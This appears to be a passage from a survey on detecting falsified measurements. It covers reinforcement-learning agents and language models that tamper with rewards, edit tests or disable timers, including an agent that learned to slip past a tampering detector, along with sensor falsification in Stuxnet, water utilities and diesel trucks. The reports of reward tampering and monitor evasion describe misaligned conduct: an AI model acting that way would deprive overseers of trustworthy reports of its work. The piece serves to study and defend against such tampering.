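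In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents artificial "needs" to explore, pick up objects and open doors, and rewarded them for satisfying those needs and for reaching a goal behind a locked door. Some agents could reset all their needs to zero with a single action, which falsified the input to the reward function rather than a reading of the outside world. Agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

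The agents would have received more reward by reaching the goal. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, and notes that in some settings they used the reset less often than a random agent would. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, the agents solved the task in all 20 runs.

A simple model could probably have detected these resets too. The needs grow at a fixed rate and normally fall only after particular events, so a monitor with a reliable record of those events could detect when all three needs dropped to zero without one. But no alarm monitored Osei's robot or Metoyer's agents, so they had no incentive to make their tampering fit such a model.

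## Experiments in which the measurements themselves are tampered with

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind trained agents that tampered with their own reward readings, and tested an alarm meant to detect the tampering. The alarm detected tampering by an agent that had trained without it, but not by one that had trained against it. In later experiments, which use text and computer code instead of simulated rooms, language models alter the tests and timers that score their work.

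### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Most simulators deliver reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel and stores the reward in a pair of blocks on the floor of a 3D room. The agent reads the reward as the distance between the blocks along one axis. Because the blocks obey the simulator's physics, the agent can push, carry or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the reading for a single step, while moving the other also falsifies every later reading.

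In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent to collect apples. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. They counted an episode as tampered if the reward the simulator wrote to the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the reward the agent read.

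| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

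The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. The agent in the last row gained nothing from the blocks, so its 6 percent is roughly the rate at which an agent disturbs them by accident. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the gap between 78 and 6 percent is far larger than the variation of about 20 points Uesato and colleagues saw between runs of the ordinary agent.

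The difference between the written and the observed reward is an ideal residual because it compares the reading with the truth. The experimenters could calculate it only because their simulator had written the true value. An overseer outside a simulation would need another source for that value.

### What training did to the detector

Uesato and colleagues trained the tampering detector, a neural network, on labelled examples of agents that did and did not tamper, then tested it on an ordinary agent it had not seen before. It detected all of that agent's tampering. It also never stopped an episode of the agent that received its true reward directly.

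The detector was then used during training. The agent lost reward in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability passed one half. This limited tampering at first, but the agent eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, whereas the ordinary agent moved one block into position. The new agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent of all episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

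This is the clearest experimental evidence that a detector's performance against one agent is a poor guide to its performance against another that trains against the detector. The agent learned to hide its tampering, without being programmed to, because tampering earned more reward when the detector missed it.

However, the detector classified behaviour rather than checking readings against a model. Such a check might have done better at first. The ordinary agent's observed rewards were roughly 300 times larger than normal, far more than the apples in the room could supply, so even a crude comparison with the number of apples collected would have exposed it. An agent penalised for failing that comparison might have used smaller falsifications, as the stealthy adversaries in the proofs do, but the experiment did not test this.

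### Asking about one action while taking another

The remaining methods in the table replace reward with approval, a supervisor's score for an action that takes its later consequences into account. The agent therefore needs to look only one step ahead. This shorter horizon alone reduced tampering, because the agent had no reason to walk across the room to reach the blocks. It still picked up the blocks when it passed them while collecting apples.

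Decoupled approval also removes that incentive. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for picking an apple and 0 for moving a block, but moving a block adds 10 to whatever score is displayed. Under ordinary approval, the agent sees a score of 10 for moving the block and 1 for picking the apple. Under decoupled approval, the extra 10 appears whenever the agent moves a block, whichever action it asked about. This raises the scores of both actions by the same amount on average, so picking the apple still scores 1 higher on average.

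For policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the proof takes one line. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true score, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi$ the policy. The average update is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]$$

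The expectation splits into a product because the agent draws $k$ independently of the action that causes $c$. The last factor is always zero, so tampering does not affect the average update.

The result depends on tampering adding the same amount to every answer. Decoupling would not stop an agent that could raise the score for one particular question, or one that fixed the display at a constant, which would leave the answers with no information. The supervisor in the experiment was also a neural network trained on the true rewards, a better judge than is available for most tasks. Even so, decoupling reduced tampering to the accidental rate without a detector.

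### Four datasets of real and fake successes

A language model that writes code can often access the tests used to evaluate it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for studying this problem. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and a hidden label that records whether the outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real success if the outcome occurred and a fake success if it did not.

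The simplest dataset uses short Python programs to represent the vault from the literature on eliciting latent knowledge. A list called the vault holds a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run code that may change the list. Each program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents.

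| Dataset | Outcome in question | Measurements | Training examples | Accuracy in predicting the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 25,000 | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in the story make its target profit? | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | 3,825 | 0.91 |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 0.75 |
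| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 0.80 |

The last column gives the chance that a trained model ranks a case in which every measurement is positive above a case in which at least one is not. Random ranking would score 0.5. The models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Each dataset has a trusted part, which is simple enough for people to be sure that it contains no tampering, and an untrusted part, which includes some tampering. The detector may use the texts and measurements from both parts, but not the hidden labels. This setup imitates a plausible way of training an AI, in which it first copies people, whose actions overseers understand, and then learns by trial and error to do things the overseers can't follow.

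Roger and colleagues score a detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. They exclude cases in which at least one measurement is negative, because the AI would not get its reward in those cases.

### Learning from measurements that disagree

A plain redundancy check would catch none of the fake successes in these datasets, because the measurements all agree in those cases. The method most similar to analytical redundancy, which did best on most of the datasets, instead learns from cases in which the measurements conflict.

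Roger and colleagues use a method they call probing for evidence of tampering. They first train a language model to predict the measurements from the text. Then they freeze the model and train a probe, a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. In the diamond dataset, the probe trains on 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 untrusted ones in which, for instance, the shine is right but the printed contents are not. Finally, they apply the probe to cases in which all the measurements are positive.

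When an AI botches its tampering, for example by replacing the picture from one camera but not the other, the readings conflict. Successful tampering leaves no such conflict, but it may look much like botched tampering inside a model that predicts both cameras' pictures. The probe therefore takes training labels from cases where the readings disagree and looks for the same pattern where they agree.

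On the diamond dataset, the probe scored 0.93, and a rival method that looks for successes unlike the trusted ones scored 0.91. A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It retrains the model to predict the individual measurements on every example, but does not train the model's overall verdict on the untrusted cases in which everything looks good. This is meant to make the verdict depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering. Retraining without those cases altogether scored 0.90, so the method probably succeeds for some other reason. Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently, saying in one place that four methods came close to a classifier trained on the hidden labels and in another that none did.

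A detector with a score of 0.93 could still raise many false alarms. Roger and colleagues set an alarm threshold without the hidden labels, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the probe's scores. They aimed to let through 5 percent of the fake successes, and the threshold let through 3.8 percent. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector this accurate would also reject more than a third of the real successes at that threshold.

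Results on the other datasets were weaker:

- On the stories, the probe did best but remained far from perfect. Some classifiers trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance, because they consistently preferred the fakes.
- On text properties, it clearly beat the simple methods but fell well short of a classifier trained on the hidden labels.
- On function correctness, nothing clearly beat the simple methods.

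The failure on function correctness is the most relevant to real software. A program with an ordinary bug passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, and 45 percent of the untrusted examples in that dataset are of this kind. Disagreement between tests there mostly comes from such bugs, so a probe trained on it learns to recognise bugs. Sensors on a tank may also disagree because of a fault, but faults are rare enough that each one is worth investigating.

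### Tampering written by hand

No agent in the benchmark learned to tamper. Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates for the diamond programs, 76 of which could lead to tampering, and had GPT-4 write the stories. GPT-4 also decided what an auditor in each story would find and whether the AI had really made its profit. Nothing in the data adapted to a detector, and REALab shows how much such adaptation can matter.

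The probe needs examples of botched tampering, but a learning agent that loses reward whenever its measurements disagree will produce fewer and fewer of them. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write such examples, or that a copy of the model could train in a safe setting with a smaller penalty for disagreement. Both remedies assume that these artificial attempts resemble the agent's own.

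Some evidence also suggests that the detectors relied on superficial patterns. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the measurement predictions barely got worse and the detection scores stayed much the same. They took this as a hint that the models were not using much of what they had learned about code. However, the scores also held up on kinds of tampering left out of training.

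Few researchers seem to have used the benchmark. Its creators followed it with *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, which relates tampering detection to the problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, with the corruptible measurements as the weak labels. They consider tampering detection more tractable than the general problem, though solving the general problem would be more valuable. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train several classifiers that agree on trusted examples but differ on some new ones, and report competitive results on the benchmark without using the untrusted measurements.

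### Language models that alter their own tests

When the benchmark appeared, there was little evidence that language models would tamper unless someone wrote the tampering for them. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found some in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery and ending with a checklist it could edit to make unfinished work look finished. Then they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

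Those rates were very low, and the researchers had designed the training that led to them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) required less preparation. It describes four training games with loopholes, one of which allows reward tampering, and finds that models often learn to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Evaluators have found the same behaviour in released models. The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1 percent) at a larger set of software tasks. METR says the likely reason for the difference is that the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In a task scored on speed, o3 disabled the step that made the timer wait for the computation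 to finish. The clock still worked, but it no longer timed the whole computation. A second clock outside the model's reach would have exposed the tampering.

These counts include shortcuts that don't alter the measurements, such as copying a reference answer, so the rate of actual tampering is lower. The same is true of the pass rates in *ImpossibleBench*, for which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions cannot pass such tests, so every pass is evidence of a shortcut. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. Some passes came from editing the tests, and others came from writing code that satisfied the tests but ignored the instructions.

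Giving the model an impossible task means the examiner knows the correct reading in advance, which is unusual in software. This works only if the model treats the impossible task like any other. Because the model cannot succeed honestly, the rate of cheating measured this way is not the rate to expect on ordinary tasks.

On ordinary tasks, evaluators mostly read the record of what the agent did. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends such reviews for finding both cheating and defects in the test. Its tool gives several language models the full record, the original score and the intended solution, if there is one. Each model gives its confidence that the agent cheated, from 1 to 10, and cites the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases where the average confidence is at least 5.

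The tool uses a threshold, as a residual test does. In a residual test on a tank, an engineer can calculate how often noise will push the residual past 5 centimetres. The tool has no equation for how often a record without tampering will average 5 out of 10, so people have to estimate the false-alarm rate by checking a sample by hand.

### Anomalies in the reward itself

Another approach looks for anomalies in the rewards an agent receives and ignores its actions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors for different kinds of reward hacking and tested them in 15 simulated environments. The detector for reward tampering summarises an episode's rewards in ten statistics, including their average, spread, trend and largest jump. A standard outlier-detection algorithm then scores the episode, and the detector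 flags it if the score is higher than 90 percent of those in the training data.

Shihab and colleagues report that 72 percent of this detector's alarms were correct and that it caught 75 percent of the tampering. It was the weakest of the six detectors on both measures, and even these figures are hard to accept. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found gaming of some kind in 21.3 percent, about 459. Reward tampering and two other categories together make up the last tenth of those, so at most about 47 episodes involved reward tampering. A threshold that flags one episode in ten would produce about 200 alarms on the labelled set, of which at most about a quarter could be correct.

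The detector also models only what rewards usually look like, not what they should be. An agent that discovers a better strategy that involves no tampering will produce unusual rewards, and one that tampers from the start of training will make false rewards look normal. Two of the other detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective, which is much closer to a redundancy check. One of them had the best results of all six, with 82 percent of alarms correct and 87 percent of cases caught. It can run only where such a measure exists, and if the agent can't corrupt that measure, a designer might do better to use it as the reward.

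*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, a January 2026 revision of the paper, extends the work to language models. An evaluator stress test changes features of an answer that should not affect its quality, such as formatting, and checks whether the score changes. The difference between the two scores should be zero, so this is a redundancy relation of a sort. The test would not reveal that someone had replaced the scoring program with one that always returns full marks, since both scores would then be the same.

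### What a plant has and software lacks

Readings from two flow meters can reveal that a gauge is jammed, because water is conserved no matter who controls the pump. Conservation also relates the tank's state at each moment to its state at the next, so a few readings can determine everything that matters about the tank.

By contrast, a program's results on a few inputs do not determine its results on the rest. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, but no law of arithmetic ties those results to what the function will return for 1 + 2. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and ten tests fix its behaviour on only ten of them. In the terms of the proofs about sensors, the state is almost entirely unobserved, so a great many wrong programs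 agree with every reading.

Software can also change all at once. A test report can go from failing to passing in a single write, with no intermediate values to detect, whereas a pump's maximum rate limits how far even a controller with full control can change the water level in a minute.

Some software does obey exact relations. The balance of an account should equal its deposits minus its withdrawals, and a similar count of dirt held for Osei's cleaning robot. But these relations hold because of code, not physical law, so an agent that can edit the code or the records can adjust both sides together. Kumar and colleagues describe an AI that runs a trading firm and secretly alters the program that values its assets. The owners could find out by selling everything, since a portfolio listed at a million dollars might fetch ten dollars. The AI does not control this measurement, but selling everything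 costs too much to do often, and the firm may lose a great deal between sales.

Tampering should be easier to detect where software acts on something physical. Roger and colleagues imagine an AI that operates a power station and hacks the electricity meters or secretly buys power from elsewhere. The fuel the station burns and the heat it gives off still limit how much electricity it can have generated, and independent instruments can measure both. For purely digital work, the nearest substitute is to run a clean copy of the tests on a machine the agent can't reach. This exposes an edited test or an altered timer without any model, but the function that doubles its first number would still pass.

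## Recorded cases of falsified sensors in control systems

Incidents at working installations show how people have found false readings outside experiments. Investigators discovered Stuxnet by examining malware, and police find tampered trucks with a second vehicle that samples their exhaust. The main public accounts of Stuxnet and of the 2026 intrusions at US water utilities mention no alarm from a model-based check. In each case, it matters which readings were false, who relied on them, what independent check existed, and how people found out. People, not learned agents, were responsible in all of these cases.

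### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware written to damage the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how it worked from its code and from evidence about the plant. Stuxnet contained two attacks that falsified readings in different ways. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the later one, from 2009, changed the speed of their rotors.

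Centrifuges at Natanz broke down often, so the plant had a protection system to keep the rest running. It isolated any centrifuge that malfunctioned, and if the pressure then rose in the others, it opened a valve to release gas. The earlier attack took over this system's controllers, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, and replayed them in a loop while the real pressure climbed. The operators' screens, the alarm software and the original control program all received the recording. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

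The plant also had sensors whose readings should have contradicted the recording. Each group of centrifuges had its own pressure sensor and a small dedicated controller for the release valve. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the malware altered the calibration of these sensors so that any pressure counted as normal. It had to do the same for the sensors where gas entered and left, because their readings would otherwise have set off an alarm. All these instruments depended on controllers that the attackers could alter, so having several instruments gave no protection.

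An observer that took its data from the same controllers would probably have missed the attack too, because the replayed readings and the control program's normal responses to them would have matched a model of the plant. This is an inference, not one of Langner's findings. The attackers needed only a short recording, not the exact model that attackers use to evade detection in the proofs.

We can also only infer what an independent measurement could have shown. A standalone pressure gauge would have shown the pressure rising while the screens showed it steady. Scales under the gas containers would have provided a redundancy relation, since gas that enters the centrifuges and does not come out must still be inside them or have leaked. Even without another instrument, an operator who deliberately changed a valve setting during the attack would have seen no response on the screens. Any of these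 checks would have had to happen at the right time, because the attack began only under a rare combination of plant conditions.

The rotor-speed attack was cruder. It ran about once a month and suspended the normal control program while running, so the stored speed readings stopped updating. Any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal values. Langner could not establish whether Natanz displayed rotor speeds, but a frozen value would have looked right because the speed is normally constant.

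Langner identifies hearing as an independent check here. On some runs the malware slowed at least 164 centrifuges almost to a stop and then brought them back to full speed. Staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection. An electricity meter outside the control system might also have registered it. This is again an inference, based on the power needed to speed up that many rotors.

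In Langner's account, VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, discovered the later version of Stuxnet in 2010 without any help from the plant's instruments. That version spread itself between Windows computers using several previously unknown software flaws and stolen security certificates, which made it conspicuous to specialists. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own that year and followed the findings published abroad.

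Frequent breakdowns also helped to hide the damage. Operators were used to seeing isolated centrifuges on their screens and routinely replaced broken ones. Langner argues that the attackers avoided destroying hundreds at once because the engineers would then have looked for a common cause and found it fairly easily. How much damage Stuxnet did is still uncertain, and Langner concedes that the problems recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had an entirely different cause. This uncertainty suggests how closely an attack can resemble a run of ordinary faults.

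### Water utilities in 2026

The controllers in a water plant are small industrial computers that read the sensors and run the pumps and valves. Some utilities leave them reachable from the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), a US government advisory published in April and updated in July, describes intrusions into such controllers since at least March. The victims included water and wastewater systems, energy companies and local governments, and a few suffered disruption and financial loss.

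The intruders altered the data on operators' screens. The advisory does not specify which quantities they changed, or whether they also falsified the readings that the controllers used. If only the screen was false, the sensors were still measuring correctly, so a second display connected directly to them would have exposed the change without any model. If the readings were already false when they entered the controller, an operator would have needed a different instrument to detect the change, such as a flow meter to check a level gauge.

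The intruders also disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without any warning to the operators, whose screens showed false information. At one victim's site, the altered program kept the ordinary functions running but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. As at Natanz, the safeguards ran on equipment that the attackers had already reached.

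Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (November 30, 2026), from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how CyberAv3ngers went from defacing operators' screens in late 2023 to manipulating safety controls by 2026. US agencies have linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its later targets were water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a news report on Unit 42's research, adds that the group could change the values operators saw once it had connected to an exposed controller.

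A plausible false value is harder to notice than a defaced screen. Some other damage in 2026 was as obvious as the defacements. Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT* carries a July notice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about attackers who changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected controllers from their networks. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some had to run equipment by hand for long periods. The notice does not name the attackers or mention false readings. Lockouts are probably easier to count than altered values, because an operator who cannot log in knows that something is wrong.

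None of these accounts mentions a model-based check, but some utilities may still have had one, because the advisory summarises intrusions at many organisations and leaves out most details of how each monitored its plant. According to the advisory, the agencies learned of the disruptions by working with the victims, and analysts examined altered program files. It does not include what first alerted each victim.

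The recommended defences are a better guide to current practice. The seven agencies advise utilities to disconnect controllers from the public internet, search their logs for suspicious connections and watch for commands that change a controller's program. None of the recommended measures checks a sensor's reading against what the water should be doing. The closest is comparing the program running on a controller with a copy known to be good. That could reveal a disabled alarm but not a jammed float, because jamming a float doesn't change the program.

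The agencies also warn that a backup may contain malicious logic. Similarly, the recordings used to build a detector may already contain false readings.

Network monitoring also has limits. According to IntelFusions, Unit 42 assessed that the attackers probably connected using the manufacturers' standard engineering software, so their traffic could resemble authorised work. A check on the physical process would not depend on recognising the intruder.

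### Trucks with false exhaust readings

Stuxnet and the water intrusions were attacks by outsiders, who falsified readings to damage a plant or conceal the damage. Vehicle owners who tamper with exhaust controls have a motive closer to that of an agent trained on reward, because they gain from feeding the engine computer false readings and lose if it detects them.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Most modern trucks remove them by injecting a urea solution, sold in Europe as AdBlue, into the exhaust ahead of a catalyst. The engine computer sets the dose from sensor readings. If part of this system fails, the on-board diagnostics should store a trouble code, light a warning lamp and eventually cut the engine's power. An owner can save money by skipping the fluid or repairs, but only if the computer keeps getting acceptable readings or stops acting on bad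 ones.

The EU-funded project DIAS studied this trade and developed defences against it. Vermeulen, Kontses and colleagues (2023), in *Tampering of environmental protection systems on vehicles*, interviewed people who sold tampering services and found that owners mainly wanted to avoid repair costs, but also to save on fluid, keep vehicles on the road and get more power. Prices ranged from a few euros to about 1,000 euros.

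Products for tampering with engine computers correspond closely to the ways a learned agent can corrupt its reward. Emulators are small electronic units that feed the computer false signals, and simpler devices shift the reading of a single sensor. Both falsify the computer's input without changing its program. Reprogramming changes the computer's software, much as an agent might alter its reward function. A fourth kind of product deletes trouble codes after the computer has stored them.

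### What the on-board diagnostics caught

The researchers ordered 35 tampering products, received 32 and tested some of them on trucks, cars and off-road machines. In five of the truck tests, emulators stopped fluid injection completely, and two of these tests produced trouble codes. Another truck emulator halved the dose. When the researchers had a truck's computer reprogrammed, the diagnostics flagged a change in one part of the exhaust system but did not flag the loss of the catalyst's fluid supply or the particle filter. Several other products didn't work.

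These numbers are too small to give a detection rate, and some of the tests were short. The tests do show that the diagnostics could catch some tampering, probably because clumsy false signals looked like a fault. On-board diagnostics were designed to find broken parts, and *Status quo of critical tampering techniques* (van den Meiracker and Vermeulen, 2020), an earlier report from the project, explains that they had no function for detecting or reporting tampering as such.

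Reprogramming a passenger car at first produced trouble codes, which disappeared after the supplier sent a fix. This resembles the REALab experiment, in which an agent trained against a detector learned to avoid it. Suppliers can learn from customers' complaints about warning lamps much as an agent learns from a penalty in training, although people have to make the changes and the process is slower. Vermeulen and colleagues found hardly any tampering products for the newest generation of vehicles but plenty for the generation before, which suggests that new safeguards hold for a while.

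To close the gap, the DIAS researchers proposed checks that amount to analytical redundancy. Vermeulen and colleagues point out that the fluid level in the tank cannot stay constant for ever, and recommend comparing each analogue sensor with others that should vary with it. As an illustration, let $V(k)$ be the volume of fluid in the tank at step $k$ and $D(k)$ the volume that the computer has recorded as injected since the previous step. Between refills,

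$$r(k) = V(k) - V(k-1) + D(k)$$

should be close to zero. If the computer has recorded the injection of five litres and the tank is as full as before, at least one of the two signals is wrong. The check is only as good as the independence of its inputs, so the project also recommended authenticating messages from sensors and protecting the computer's software against unauthorised changes.

DIAS later worked on detecting previously unseen kinds of tampering. Its results on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, include an anomaly detector that the team built into a demonstration vehicle. *Hardening environmental protection systems against tampering*, a CORDIS article, reports that the project's defences succeeded in security tests and at two hacking events with independent experts. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so this success is hard to compare with the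 testbed results for industrial plants.

Vermeulen and colleagues expected the project to contribute to Euro 7, an EU emission standard then in preparation. The standard was planned to include on-board monitoring, with each vehicle continuously measuring its own emissions throughout its use. They considered it essential to secure the data because the monitoring would have to rely on signals from the vehicle itself. If a tampering device can reach the sensors, more thorough monitoring does not make the measurements more independent.

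### Measuring exhaust from another vehicle

Roadside teams can measure a truck's emissions without its sensors. Schmidt, Pöhler and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of high emitting heavy duty vehicles using Plume Chasing*, report results for 4,969 trucks tested in six European countries between 2016 and 2023. They drove behind each truck, drew in air from its exhaust plume and measured the nitrogen oxides ($\mathrm{NO_x}$) and carbon dioxide in it.

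The plume thins out by an unknown amount before it reaches the instruments, so the concentration of nitrogen oxides means little by itself. The team therefore calculated a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\sum_t \bigl([\mathrm{NO_x}](t) - [\mathrm{NO_x}]_{\mathrm{bg}}(t)\bigr)}{\sum_t \bigl([\mathrm{CO_2}](t) - [\mathrm{CO_2}]_{\mathrm{bg}}(t)\bigr)}$$

The terms marked "bg" are background levels in the surrounding air. Dilution reduces both gases in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ratio. Carbon dioxide shows how much fuel the engine burned, so the team can convert the ratio into nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel, and then per kilowatt-hour of engine work. The method resembles analytical redundancy, except that every measurement comes from outside the truck.

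The Euro VI standard limits a truck's nitrogen oxide emissions to 460 milligrams per kilowatt-hour. To allow for measurement error and normal variation, the team called a truck suspicious above 1,200 and a high emitter above 2,200. Two trucks with emulators had emitted between 5,000 and 6,000 in earlier tests, and an engine with all its nitrogen oxide controls disabled typically exceeds 12,000.

These figures also suggest that an owner who kept emissions below the threshold would lose much of the benefit of tampering. Suppose a truck would emit 5,500 milligrams without any fluid, and the fluid it needs is proportional to the nitrogen oxides it removes. Keeping emissions down to 1,200 milligrams would then take about 85 percent of the usual amount of fluid. Because emissions rise as the owner saves more, even a fairly loose threshold can limit the gain.

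The share of suspicious or high emitters varied widely:

| Where and when | Suspicious or high emitters |
|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | 28% |
| Denmark, 2020 | 16% |
| Germany, 2023 | 8% |
| Slovakia, 2023 | 34% |
| Czechia, 2023 | 41% |

High emissions do not prove tampering, since a broken or cold catalyst also raises emissions. Authorities in five countries stopped and inspected 141 of the flagged trucks. They found tampering in 38 percent of the high emitters they inspected in Czechia in 2022 and in 27 percent of those in Denmark in 2020. Among trucks that were merely suspicious, the figures were 0 percent in Czechia and 10 percent in Denmark. Some of the other trucks had defects, and some Volvos in Czechia had missed a mandatory software update.

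Vermeulen and colleagues cite an estimate, based partly on roadside inspections, that owners have tampered with up to 10 percent of trucks in the EU. The CORDIS article gives around 10 percent for all vehicles under the Euro 5 and 6 standards. This broader claim is doubtful because Vermeulen and colleagues knew of no comparable information for passenger cars.

### When inspectors trust the false reading

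Tampering can also mislead the inspectors looking for it. In Belgium in 2021, inspectors attributed most of the high emissions to catalysts that had not yet warmed up. Schmidt and colleagues doubt this, because the trucks had been driving long enough to reach the motorway and many kept emitting at a high level throughout the measurement. Tampering with a temperature sensor can make a catalyst appear cold, and they suspect that inexperienced inspectors believed such readings.

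Their reasoning shows how a model can expose a false reading. A catalyst that really is cold warms up as the truck drives, so emissions should fall, as they did for some of the Belgian trucks. Where emissions stayed high, a cold catalyst did not fit the measurements taken behind the truck. The team has not confirmed tampering in these trucks and suggests checking the temperature independently with a thermal camera.

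Even a physical search can miss an emulator hidden in the wiring, because finding it can require taking much of the truck apart. In Austria in 2022, inspectors found no defect in five trucks with constantly very high emissions. Schmidt and colleagues therefore think the true share of tampered trucks may be higher than inspectors found.

Drivers also seem to respond to the checks. When police used fixed inspection points, fewer trucks came past and a smaller share of them were high emitters. Schmidt and colleagues think drivers warned one another and either avoided the area or switched their emission controls back on. In the 2022 Czech campaign, 70 percent of the trucks measured at night were suspicious or high emitters, compared with 39 percent during the day, when police carried out their checks. Avoidance is a plausible explanation, though different kinds of truck may travel at night.

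Some devices behave differently under test without any action by the driver. *Stationary NOx Measurements*, a report published by the Danish road traffic authority, explains that certain emulators let the exhaust system work normally at low speed. A measurement on a parked truck, even with an independent instrument, therefore cannot settle whether the owner has tampered with the truck. The report recommends combining it with other methods, such as following trucks on the road.

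### The falsifications nobody found

Recorded incidents include only the falsifications that somebody discovered, and Stuxnet almost went undiscovered. Someone submitted a sample of the earlier version, which replayed sensor readings, to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks this version might never have been discovered if the attackers had not released the later, more conspicuous one.

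Recorded cases make falsification look cruder than it is, because crude falsifications are more likely to be discovered. Suppose 100 crude falsifications each have a 50 percent chance of discovery and 100 careful ones each have a 2 percent chance. The record would contain about 50 crude cases and two careful ones, which would suggest that 96 percent of falsifications were crude when only half were.

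The truck inspections have a similar bias. Authorities inspected trucks that the roadside teams had already flagged for high emissions, so the results provide little information about tampering on trucks whose emissions were normal when measured. A device that was inactive when the measuring vehicle came up behind the truck would not appear in the figures.

Published cases may also leave out successful detections. Government advisories and malware analyses usually begin with an intrusion that did some damage or with malicious code that somebody found. A plant whose detector exposed a false reading early might correct it and publish nothing. The lack of reported alarms from model-based checks is therefore weak evidence that such checks fail. A detector may also have sounded an alarm that engineers mistook for an ordinary fault. They would have replaced the sensor and recorded a faulty gauge,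 and the case would now be counted as a detected fault instead of detected tampering.
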